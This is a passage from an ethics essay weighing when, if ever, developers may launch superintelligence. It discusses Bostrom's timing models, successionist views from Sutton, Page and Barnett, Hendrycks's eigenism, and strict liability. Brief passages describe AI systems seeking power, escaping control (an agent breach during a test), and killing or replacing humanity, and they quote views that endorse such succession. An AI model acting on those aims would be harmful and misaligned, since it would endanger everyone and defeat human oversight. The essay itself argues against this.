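A rough calculation shows how a year's delay could change people's chances of living to benefit from advanced AI. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8% of those alive. Suppose a launch today would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone, and a year of safety research would reduce this to 9%. If developers launch now, the average person has a 90% chance of living to benefit. If they wait, the chance is 99.2% × 91%, or about 90.3%, so waiting is slightly better. If the research reduced the risk only to 9.5%, the chance would be 99.2% × 90.5%, or about 89.8%, and launching now would be better.

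On this rough count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should launch immediately, because even a perfect year of safety research could remove only half a point. But if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone who puts the risk at 10% should wait, because the first year would cut it by a full point.

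Bostrom's timing models overstate the harm of waiting because he assumes that people face the same risk of death every year. For people to live 40 more years on average, that risk has to be 2.5% a year, about three times the real figure, since most people are far from old age and unlikely to die soon. If the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula makes an immediate launch optimal. With the real death rate, the optimal wait is roughly four years. This correction changes his advice at about the level of risk that Hubinger and others believe AI poses, though it doesn't refute his approach.

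Bostrom then adds other considerations to the timing model. People may care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts them by 3% a year. Life after superintelligence may be better, so he also tries counting each year of it as two. And few people would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, so he makes each extra year worth less the more years a person has. The table shows the best delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports for the case where safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

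| What the model includes | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year worth less than the last | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

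The best delay also depends on how fast safety research progresses. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and only length of life counts. If research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, people should wait only 1.7 years, because by then the danger is small. If it removes 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk very little while people kept dying. Long delays are best when the rate is between these two.

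People who followed these models would still take very large risks. With all the considerations in the table included, if the risk of killing everyone started at 50% and research removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, they would launch when the risk was still about 21%. If research removed only 1% a year, they would wait 4.4 years and launch at a 48% risk.

In these models, people could launch superintelligence today. In a later model, Bostrom includes the years before AGI exists, when safety researchers can study only weaker systems. He expects them to learn much faster once they can test AGI itself. He supposes they would reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, then more slowly. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause after it arrives is about four to nine months. At a starting risk of 50%, it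 is about 16 months.

Bostrom finds that it can even be worth reaching AGI sooner and pausing once it exists, because researchers would do their most useful work after that point. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a pause that came too early might make people less willing to pause again when it mattered, and that a badly designed one could move research to less careful countries or to the military, or turn into a permanent ban.

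His case for speed depends on the system being safe until it is launched, since in his models disaster can happen only at launch. He recognises that the launch may be gradual and expects his conclusions to hold in that case too. But OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a test. If a much more capable system could escape in the same way, getting to AGI sooner would bring forward the danger as well as the safety research.

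### Who chooses the operation

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". Decker expects that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they already take risks every day for smaller pleasures. Häggström thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. Neither gives survey evidence. The 64% of Americans who wanted proof of safety first fit Häggström's guess better, although the pollsters did not ask them to weigh the risk against a much longer life.

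Decker's question also leaves out the size of the risk, and people might accept a 1% risk but refuse a 20% risk. Even if he had guessed correctly, hypothetical consent would be a weak justification. One could reply to Häggström that people who refuse have misunderstood their own interests, perhaps because they imagine spending centuries in a frail body. Häggström calls this paternalism. He says he doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject the kind that offers people long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

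Bostrom's main defence is that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also asks readers not to fixate on the numbers. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for speed and then disown the conclusion when someone challenges it. He fears that policymakers will take the paper literally and that it will encourage Amodei to press on. Häggström has a point, since "swift to harbor" is advice, however carefully Bostrom qualifies it. But Bostrom's calculation could be correct even if policymakers misuse it.

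The surgery comparison also treats humanity as a single patient. A heart patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself, but building superintelligence would put everyone through the same operation at once, whether they are dying or in perfect health.

Suppose a launch now would carry a 10% risk, and a woman of 90 has a 15% chance of dying within a year. She has a 90% chance of surviving a launch today. If developers wait a year, her chance of surviving both the year and the launch is at most 85%, even if they make the system perfectly safe. A healthy 20-year-old has only about a 0.07% chance of dying this year. He would be better off waiting even if a year's research cut the risk only from 10% to 9.9%.

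Bostrom accepts that old, sick or poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than healthy, comfortable people. Many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off, and he argues that this favours launching sooner. He disagrees with the objection that the young have a stronger claim to protection because a person who has lived for 70 years has already had a full life. He thinks this confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

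He is probably right that healthy years are worth as much to a 75-year-old as to a 25-year-old, but this doesn't show that developers may put a child at risk to give older people those years. If developers wait, the child will most likely still be alive to benefit from a safer system. Anyone who thinks the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help will give more weight to the child's complaint that a launch exposes him to being killed than to a 90-year-old's complaint that a delay leaves her to die of old age.

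### Killing some people so that others live longer

If only expected years of life count, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no different from the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom writes in a footnote that *p* could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Suppose a developer could give 3% of people 1,400 more years each by killing everyone else. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, more than the present average of 40, so the killing would be an improvement by the simple model's measure.

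The problem remains at lower risks. Killing 800 million people so that everyone else could live for another 1,400 years would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 to 1,260 years. Most people would still consider it one of the worst crimes imaginable, and the average does not account for the victims' rights.

Bostrom has replied that he did not mean to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching increases life expectancy at any risk up to that level, and he built the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He has also said that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are equally good or bad by some measure. Such a massacre would also leave the victims far worse off than the survivors, which matters to people who care about equality.

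These replies help the developers very little. If an increase in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable, a developer needs further justification for imposing it. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress might excuse a government that decides not to ban AI, but a developer builds and launches the system. Extinction is more equal than a massacre, but only because nobody survives to be better off than the victims. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues will think extinction is worse, since the 3% who survived the massacre, about 240 million people, could rebuild.

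### Wanting more than a long life

Bostrom recognises that people care about others. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. But her grandchildren might want an early launch for her sake, and he suggests that these wishes roughly cancel out.

Häggström objects that this covers only concern for people already alive, while he also cares about future generations. Even someone who gives no weight to future people can accept this objection, because Häggström is an existing person who wants humanity to continue. If existing people's welfare is what matters, and they fare worse when their deepest wishes fail, extinction harms them in a way that Bostrom's models leave out.

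Even a modest concern for the future could make the best launch date much later. In Bostrom's first timing model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, people maximize their life expectancy by launching after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

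Bostrom also planned to work out the best timing for future generations, but in the note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he writes that this analysis "might never get done". He acknowledges that without it, his results can't show which launch date would be best overall. They also don't show which date existing people would choose if they could act on everything they care about.

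### How much depends on the lifespan figure

No treatment has yet stopped anyone from ageing, and Bostrom has said that he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. The exact figure makes little difference to his simple model, since 400 years would still give a limit of 90%. In the PDF of his paper, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version he instead writes "plausible", which is about the strongest claim anyone can justify.

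A better objection is that people may not need superintelligence to live much longer. If ordinary medicine or more limited AI could slow ageing, fewer people would die while developers made superintelligence safer. Bostrom grants that it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. He expects such a breakthrough to be more likely if AGI is still decades away, but he gives no probability. Someone who thinks the breakthrough fairly likely should therefore favour longer delays than most of his tables give.

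Bostrom's models also treat death as the worst that can happen. People who lived on in permanent servitude under an AI system, or under the few people who controlled it, might be worse off than if they had died. Counting this possibility would lower the risk worth taking. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. The acceptable chance of building one could then be higher than the acceptable chance of extinction.

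### What is left of the commitment

If Bostrom's argument succeeds, it is a reason against committing not to launch until the risk falls below a fixed level. A developer that promised never to launch while the risk was above 1%, for example, might have to wait decades if safety research went slowly. Many of the people it had promised to protect would die in the meantime, and by his measure they would have been better off without the promise.

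But his argument also gives people a reason to want a different commitment. They gain most if the developer delays the launch for as long as the added safety from each further year outweighs the deaths during that year. A company with investors and rivals has reasons to launch earlier that are unrelated to anyone's life expectancy. If it justifies its gamble by what people stand to gain, it should be willing to commit to the timing that would benefit them most.

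Bostrom's model of safety testing supports this. In it, people launch if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly, rather than launching on a fixed date. If AGI is five years away and safety research removes 10% of the risk each year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 15% to 11.5%. Bostrom notes that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A developer could show it was willing by promising in advance to let outside testers decide.

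Many of the pauses he favours are also longer than one company could manage alone. They range from a few months to several years, and he estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If a company hurried towards AGI and planned to pause at the end, its rivals might catch up before it finished its tests. The developers would need to agree on the pause before they reached AGI.

A commitment based on this argument would also have to cover the benefits. In Bostrom's simple model, everyone gets the longer life. A developer that tells a farmer she stands to gain 1,360 years of life should promise her the treatment. Otherwise, she may be taking the risk so that the developer's investors can live longer.

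None of this gives the developer permission to go ahead, and a defender of rights would still want a low limit on the risk. This limit would conflict most sharply with Bostrom's argument if the danger was great and safety research had stalled. When he counts only length of life and assumes no further safety progress, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk. A developer that had promised to stay below 1% would have to stop, perhaps for good. On Bostrom's figures, keeping that promise would leave each person with 30 fewer expected years of life than launching would, since a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 and people have only 40 otherwise. A defender of rights would answer that the developer had no right to take a 95% chance of killing people to seek those extra years for them.

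## Loyalty to fellow humans and the case for replacing them

Bostrom judges the launch of advanced AI by what people now alive would gain or lose. Some AI researchers care more about what comes after those people. If AI systems turned out to be wiser and happier than humans, a future that belonged to those systems might be better than a human one. Successionism is the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. A developer who held this view could estimate the risk of human extinction at 10% and consider that only a weak objection to going ahead.

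### The case for succession

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award and pioneered reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), has defended AI succeeding humans more openly than most. In a 2015 talk he asked his audience to imagine that AI systems take over and kill everyone, then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Humans had succeeded earlier species, and he thought it arrogant to expect our own form to last for ever. He later told Jacobin, for its article *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

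AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay against such views, quotes a more conditional remark by Sutton, who said he thought human extinction would be OK if people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". He has also called succession inevitable and told people to prepare for it without fear. Even if it is inevitable, that does little to justify hastening it, just as a murderer can't use the fact that everybody dies eventually as a defence.

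Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a similar view. Yudkowsky and Soares reprint a New York Times account of a conversation between Page and Musk in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online material for their book. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would then destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. This is a second-hand report of a private conversation, so it is weaker evidence of Page's views than Sutton's public talks are of Sutton's.

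The economist Robin Hanson argues from evolution that people should treat future AI systems more like children than like invaders. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he writes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AI systems as our descendants in the literal Darwinian sense, since they inherit our culture if not our DNA.

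Hanson adds that the descendants most worth indulging include those "who least hurt other descendants". An AI system that killed everyone would kill all our children, so it would do very badly on this test. Once built, it would also be a rival living alongside us rather than only a future descendant. The larger problem with arguments from evolution is that a tendency to spread is no sign of merit, since harmful things such as viruses also spread very well.

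### Whether "fellow human" is a reason

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 to criticise the way people treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous by arguing that favouring a being merely because it is human is as arbitrary as favouring a person because they are white. Page extended the charge to people who favour humans over machines. On this view, if a digital mind could think and feel as much as a person can, species alone would not be a good enough reason to prefer the person.

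In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams argues that people need no better reason to favor other humans than that they are human. He agrees with critics of human self-importance that humans don't matter to the universe, but he thinks nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view. People can therefore care especially about other humans without believing that humans have a special rank in the universe, just as a woman can visit her father in hospital without believing that he is the most important patient there.

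Williams also thinks the preference for humans differs from racism. Racists usually feel a need to back up their preference with false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people accept "she's a human being" as a reason without further support. He thinks concern for animals is part of a decent human life, and that preferring humans doesn't justify cruelty to animals.

Williams tests his view by imagining that fair-minded and well-informed aliens come to Earth, study its inhabitants and conclude that things would go better if they removed humanity. Some people might feel obliged to agree with the aliens. Williams thinks we should ask those people, "Which side are you on?"

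Singer replied that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubters look like traitors, and that it distracts people from asking what is right. Williams's contrast with racism is also fairly weak, since many racists have treated race as a sufficient reason in itself. Favoring humans could still be an unfair prejudice even though nearly everyone does it.

In *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2009), Julian Savulescu asks what people would owe to beings better than themselves. He thinks moral status depends on what a being is like, not on its species, so humans could have serious duties to such beings. This raises the worry that a superintelligence might matter more than a person, just as most people think a person matters more than a mouse. But we don't have to accept that status keeps rising with ability. Most people don't think a genius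 has a stronger right to life than her neighbour, and they could also deny that a superintelligence has a stronger right to life than an ordinary person.

Singer is right that loyalty can't settle what is just. But the people in Williams's story don't need to appeal to loyalty, because they can object that the aliens are planning to get rid of them. They could make the same objection if the newcomers were human.

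### Eigenism

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. He has tried to give partiality a stronger justification than Williams did. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) starts from the idea that personal identity is a matter of degree. On this view, a person is a pattern of memories, values and relationships, and parts of that pattern also exist in other people. For example, a wife may remember things about her husband that nobody else knows. Hendrycks proposes that people should care about others in proportion to how much of their own pattern those others carry.

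For an agent with pattern *u*, the value of an outcome is

S = Σ c(i) × w(i),

where w(i) is the wellbeing of individual *i* and c(i), "connectedness", is the share of the agent's pattern that *i* carries. If c is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, the formula gives egoism. If it is 1 for every being that can feel, it gives utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total wellbeing. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie in between.

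He suggests calculating connectedness by dividing the credit for each piece of information among everyone who carries it. In an invented example, Anna's pattern has 100 equal pieces. She alone has 60 of them, she shares 30 with only her daughter, and 10 are common to all 1,000 people in her town, including the two of them. Her connectedness to her daughter is (30/2 + 10/1,000)/100 = 0.1501. Her connectedness to a stranger in the town is (10/1,000)/100 = 0.0001. A benefit to her daughter therefore counts about 1,500 times as much as the same benefit to the stranger.

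This calculation also counts against replacing people with AI. Suppose AI systems replaced the whole town and carried only the 10 common pieces, which they had learned from human writing. Together they would have a weight of 0.1, whether they numbered a thousand or a trillion. If they were as happy as the townspeople had been, Anna would consider nine-tenths of the value lost. Utilitarians, by contrast, would have to prefer a large enough number of barely happy AI systems to a smaller number of very happy people.

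But the formula limits only how much the number of beings counts. If each AI system were more than ten times as happy as a person, replacing humans would be an improvement even by Anna's measure. The AI Frontiers essay recommends eigenism because it does not favour replacing humans, but also warns that AI systems might be capable of far more pleasure than people are. Hendrycks replies that an alien "utility monster", a being that turns resources into enormous pleasure, gets no weight because it has no connection to a human community. But an AI system trained on human culture would have some connection, so its pleasure would still get some weight.

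The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes several other objections in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. If a stranger's child resembled a father more closely than his own child did, Hendrycks' theory would tell him to save the stranger's child. The blogger also argues that parents help their children for the children's sake, not because the children carry part of them. Finally, the theory implies that if a million identical copies of someone were already being tortured, making another million would hardly be bad.

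Sharing out the credit also has an odd effect on deaths. If Anna's daughter died, Anna would become the only carrier of the 30 pieces they had shared, and the weights would still add up to 1. If everyone in the town were equally happy, the total would not change at that moment. It would fall only because of Anna's grief, or later because her daughter was no longer there to carry on the pattern. Hendrycks says that better measures of connectedness may exist, and that eigenism doesn't have to discount shared information in this way. But without that discount, he would lose his main argument against replacing people with a vast number of AI systems.

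The most serious objection is that a theory based on resemblance might excuse racism. If people should care more about those who are like them, a white person seems to have some reason to favour other white people. Hendrycks answers that common characteristics such as race give only "negligible reasons for rational concern". Under the formula, a characteristic shared by a billion people gives each of them a billionth of the credit. Bentham's Bulldog replies that race should give no reason at all. Hendrycks's answer is also weaker for small groups. A characteristic shared by only 1,000 people gives each of them a million times as much credit as one shared by a billion, so members of a tiny ethnic group would have a much stronger reason to favour one another.

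Someone could defend loyalty to humans without defending loyalty to a race by basing partiality on relationships instead of resemblance. A mother owes her daughter special care because of their relationship, however different they are. Strangers of the same race have no such relationship, but human strangers in general don't have much of one either. So it is hard to find a basis for loyalty that covers all humans without also supporting loyalty to a race.

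Partiality also does more to justify helping some people first than to justify harming others. A father may save his own child from a fire before a stranger's, but he may not run over a stranger's child while rushing his own to hospital. The case against developers is about possible harm, so it does not depend on a duty to put humans first.

### If AI minds count equally

Matthew Barnett, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that impartial utilitarians have much less reason to delay AI than they usually think. An AI system that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and could build a civilisation across the galaxy, so he thinks they are wrong to treat AI, as they often do, like an asteroid that would kill everyone and prevent all later generations from existing. Someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible, whichever species enjoys it, has no reason in principle to prefer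 a human civilisation to an AI one.

Barnett argues that the main loss would then be the deaths of people now alive. He says this would be a terrible tragedy and that he does not want AI to replace anyone by force. But AI could also extend their lives, so his position is close to Bostrom's argument. He thinks people who put the risk below about 15% have good personal reasons to want faster development, while those who put it above 50% have reason to want delay. He suspects that many supporters of delay who call themselves utilitarians are really motivated by attachment to the human species.

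An AI civilisation might be worth much less than a human one, for example if AI systems felt nothing. Barnett replies that it might also be worth more, and that without evidence we should assume neither. This reply works only if the two possibilities balance almost exactly. If we use Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, and an AI civilisation would on average be worth 1% less than a human one, then cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth 10¹⁶ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10¹² lives. At 62 million deaths a year, that would justify a delay of about 16,000 years.

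If the AI civilisation were instead worth 1% more, replacing humanity would kill eight billion people but bring a gain equivalent to 10¹⁴ lives, so extinction would be the better option by the same calculation. Nobody can estimate the value of an AI civilisation with anything close to that precision, so a developer can't use such a calculation to justify going ahead. Barnett is right that impartial utilitarians can't simply assume that the human future is better, but they also can't assume that the two are equal.

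He also compares replacement by AI to the ordinary way one generation dies and the next takes over. But children don't normally kill their parents to take their place, and most parents chose to have children.

### From good successors to killing people

Successionists sometimes run together three claims that people should judge separately:

- AI minds may matter as much as human minds.
- A future without humans could be good.
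- It is permissible to bring that future about at the expense of people now alive.

Someone can accept that AI minds matter, and that they could have a good future without us, and still think it wrong to kill anyone to bring that future about. Suppose a landlord wants new tenants, and correctly believes that they would matter as much as his present tenants and would be happier in the building. It would still be wrong for him to burn the building down with the present tenants inside, or to do something that has a one-in-ten chance of burning it down.

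To justify the fire, the landlord would have to add that people may do whatever produces the most wellbeing, no matter who dies. Some consequentialists accept this principle, but it would also permit a developer to kill all eight billion people and replace them with eight billion slightly happier humans. Objecting to that would not be speciesist, because both groups are human.

A developer wrongs nobody by leaving an AI system unbuilt, just as a couple wrong nobody by not having a child. AI systems that already existed and could suffer would have claims of their own, which might sometimes conflict with human interests. But the claims of minds that don't exist yet can't justify endangering people to create them.

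A good future for AI might not require getting rid of humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Bostrom and Carl Shulman consider a compromise in which AI systems that benefit enormously from resources get 99.99% of them and humans get 0.01%. AI Frontiers objects that this still shows what utilitarians prioritize, and that if forced to choose, they would probably choose the AI systems. That may be true of many utilitarians, but the compromise also shows that AI systems would have to give up very little for humans to survive, so even someone who cares mostly about digital minds has little reason to want people gone.

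Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the "consensus view", that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut people's lives short against their will. Torres and some other philosophers think nothing else about extinction would be bad. If everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity died out peacefully, they would see nothing to regret. Others think extinction would also be bad because of what would be lost afterwards. Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

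Even most people who think a world without humans would be better share the consensus view that killing people to bring it about is wrong. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that humanity should die out, but he wants people to stop having children and rejects killing as a means. There are a few exceptions, such as a radical environmental group that has called for engineered diseases to wipe out humanity.

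The consensus view is enough to support a duty to the people developers put at risk. A developer that takes a 10% chance of killing everyone risks ending billions of lives early. Its duty to protect those people doesn't depend on humanity's cosmic importance or on loyalty to the species, so it would owe the same protection to eight billion intelligent aliens.

Successionists could therefore commit to protecting people without giving up their hopes for AI. They could promise that AI will take over only if people freely agree and that nobody will be killed in the process. Some forms of succession would be consistent with that promise, for example if people chose over several centuries to have fewer children and leave more of the world to machines. When Sutton asks whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed us all, he is asking people to accept a very different outcome.

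### Valuing other minds and still objecting

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of what successionists say about AI minds but still oppose building superintelligence now. They write that they care about minds in general, including minds that run on computer chips and have values nothing like ours. They also want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They think stopping for now would protect both people alive today and the chance of a good future for other kinds of mind.

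They give several reasons. Killing everyone would be a tragedy even if something wonderful came afterwards. A superintelligence might not be conscious. If it were, it still might not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds, because most possible goals are about something else. It could then take all the resources within its reach and prevent any other civilisation, including alien ones, from developing there. So people who like the idea of a strange and varied future shouldn't hand control to a system that doesn't value variety.

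Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer reassures himself that an AI system's values will at least be complex. The system then kills everyone, spreads through the galaxies, destroys young alien civilisations, and covers everything with elaborate puppet shows in which no two speeches are alike. The shows are complex, but nobody is there to watch them, and the system has never felt anything.

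Much of this depends on Yudkowsky and Soares being right that developers can't yet control what a superintelligence would want. If a developer could reliably build a conscious system that valued other minds, Yudkowsky and Soares would mostly stop worrying about a dead universe, but they would still object to killing people. A successionist who wants worthy successors has as much reason as anyone to check that developers can build them. If nobody can yet tell whether a new system would create a flourishing civilisation or a dead universe, a successionist should want developers to wait.

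### Why successionist ideas spread

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why anyone finds succession attractive. He looks at ideas much as a biologist looks at organisms, asking what helps them spread whether or not they are true. He thinks one reason people adopt an idea is that it relieves a conflict between their existing beliefs.

People who build AI want to see themselves as good, but many of them know the arguments that their work could kill everyone. They have learned to think of technology as progress, but it is sad to imagine machines making human skill and effort pointless. Few people want to be on the losing side of history. Believing that replacing humanity is a noble next step makes these worries easier to bear and lets builders see themselves as heroes. Kulveit notes that people can assemble this belief from familiar ideas, such as that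 humans are cruel and destructive, that moral concern should keep expanding, or that history has a direction nobody can change. He suggests that chatbots may also help spread milder versions when they talk to users about partnership between humans and AI.

This might explain why successionism appeals to people in the industry, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. People can believe something true because it comforts them. One reader pointed out that a similar story could explain belief in AI doom, which may appeal to some people because it makes them feel they have important secret knowledge. If such explanations refuted beliefs, they would also refute the warnings about extinction.

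Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately. In reply to the reader, he said that questions about what is valuable are so hard that clever people can find impressive reasons for almost any answer. He therefore expects people to choose the answer that suits them unless they are unusually careful, and he adds that hardly any philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he describes. The lack of support among philosophers is weak evidence, but his warning about convenient answers is fair. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, guesses that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, according to AI Frontiers. Someone who builds AI for a living and reaches that conclusion has good reason to ask people with nothing to gain from it to check the argument.

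## What it adds to create a powerful agent on purpose

The dam, the taxi and Tom's experiment could all kill people, but none would be trying to. Water from a burst dam runs downhill, so anyone who reaches high ground is safe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. An AI system that could plan ahead and had the wrong aims might well try to gain power over people, because that would help it achieve almost any aim. It would then work against everyone who wanted to stop it.

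Some people compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a smarter species. Carlsmith thinks the comparison is suggestive but leaves out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of the process that produces an AI system. That control could make AI less dangerous to us than we have been to chimpanzees. It also makes AI developers responsible for the result in a way that chimpanzees were not responsible for how humans turned out.

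### Tools, animals, children and agents

How responsible a maker or keeper is for later harm depends on at least four things, and an autonomous AI system combines them in an unusual way.

| | Is the harm foreseeable? | Can the maker or keeper still stop it? | Do its own choices relieve them? | Did they choose to bring it into being? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | Usually, from tests and past accidents | Often, by a recall, and the user can switch it off | It makes none, though the user's choices may | Yes |
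| Tiger in a private zoo | Yes, in general terms | Only while the cage holds | No | Usually not, but the keeper chose to keep it |
| Child | Rarely | Less and less as the child grows up | Mostly, once the child is an adult | Usually, but not with a chosen character |
| Autonomous AI | Yes, and some developers predict it | Perhaps not, if it outwits them | Doubtful | Yes, and they try to shape its character |

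A tiger decides whom to bite, but its keeper is still responsible, because a tiger can't understand laws or promises and the keeper knew it might bite. If a 30-year-old man robs a bank, though, most people blame him and not his mother, because he could have obeyed the law and she had no particular reason to expect the robbery. The police can also arrest him, since he is no stronger than other people.

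A developer could not clear itself by saying, as a parent might about a child, that the AI system made its own decision, even if the system were intelligent enough to deserve blame. Suppose a prison governor frees a man who he believes has a one-in-ten chance of committing murder, and the man kills someone. The murderer is guilty, but the governor must still justify releasing him.

Developers don't fully control the aims their systems end up with, and they could also offer this as an excuse. It would be a fair one for a developer who discovered the problem too late. But a developer who knows beforehand that it can't reliably choose a system's aims still decides whether to create the system. Not knowing what the aims will be is a reason to take more care over that decision.

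### Liability without fault

In the 1860s, in *Rylands v Fletcher*, English courts held a man liable for the damage caused when a dangerous thing escaped from his land, even though he had not been careless. John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. Rylands had not known about the shafts. Mr Justice Blackburn held that anyone who brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must "keep it in at his peril".

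The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868 but limited it to unusual uses of land. Lord Cairns added that if the water had collected there naturally, Fletcher could not have complained. Rylands was liable because he had put the water there. A developer that trains a powerful AI system has likewise brought the danger into the world, unlike someone who fails to protect people from an asteroid.

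American courts developed this into a rule about "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. The American Law Institute's current summary of the rule covers an activity if it carries a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. By Hubinger's estimate, building superintelligence with today's methods would meet the risk requirement. Very few companies train frontier models, so training them is uncommon even though hundreds of millions of people use AI, just as transporting explosives is uncommon even though many people drive.

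English courts also require that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred. In 1993 a tannery whose solvents had seeped into a public water supply escaped liability under this rule, because nobody could have predicted the contamination when the spills happened. Developers who have publicly warned that AI might kill everyone would struggle to use that defence.

Strict liability, or liability without fault, does not imply that an activity is wrong. Rylands could keep a reservoir as long as he paid for any damage it caused. Making him pay compensates his neighbours and gives him a reason to consider whether he needs a reservoir at all. If he were liable only for carelessness, he could build as many as he liked and leave his neighbours to bear the cost of accidents that care could not prevent.

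This arrangement would fail long before an AI system killed everyone. Suppose a court set damages at $1 million per death. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for a million deaths, and any further deaths would cost its owners nothing. After extinction there would be no claimants, court or company. The developers would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but liability is supposed to make them take other people's losses into account as well.

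Courts could impose extra damages for near misses, and legislators could make developers buy insurance before training a model. Both would help mainly with smaller accidents, though insurers might also insist on inspections. People at risk could ask a judge to forbid the work in advance, but judges usually want evidence that serious harm is imminent and likely, so a 10% chance might not persuade them.

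The usual reason for letting someone run an abnormally dangerous activity is that they will pay for any harm it causes. A developer of superintelligence can't offer this, so it owes people something else before it creates the system. For example, it could promise to wait for an independent inspection, or legislators could require a licence, as they do for nuclear power stations.

### What Frankenstein owed, and when

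In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818), a student called Victor Frankenstein builds a living being eight feet tall and runs from the room when it opens its eyes. The creature wanders off alone and learns to speak by spying on a family, but people react with horror and violence whenever he approaches them. He then murders Victor's young brother and plants evidence on a servant, Justine. Victor is sure she is innocent, but he doesn't tell the court about the creature because he expects people to think him mad, and she is hanged. During the trial, Victor blames his own "curiosity and lawless devices" for what is happening.

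The creature later tells Victor that misery made him a fiend. He asks for a female companion and promises to take her to the wilds of South America, far from people. Victor agrees and half builds her, but then fears that she might be even more violent than the creature, that she might refuse to honour "a compact made before her creation", and that the pair might have children who would threaten humanity. He tears her to pieces, and in revenge the creature kills Victor's closest friend and then his bride. Before he dies, Victor says that he had a duty to make the creature happy, but a greater duty to human beings, because more happiness and misery was at stake.

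Before the creature existed, Victor already owed it to his neighbours not to secretly make a being he couldn't restrain, with no plan for what to do if he succeeded. He owed the creature nothing yet, since there was nobody to owe it to. Once the creature was alive, Victor owed him the care that a parent owes a child. He ought to have known this, because in the 1831 edition he recalls how conscious his own parents were of their duties to him. He also owed people a warning about the creature, and Justine died because he kept quiet.

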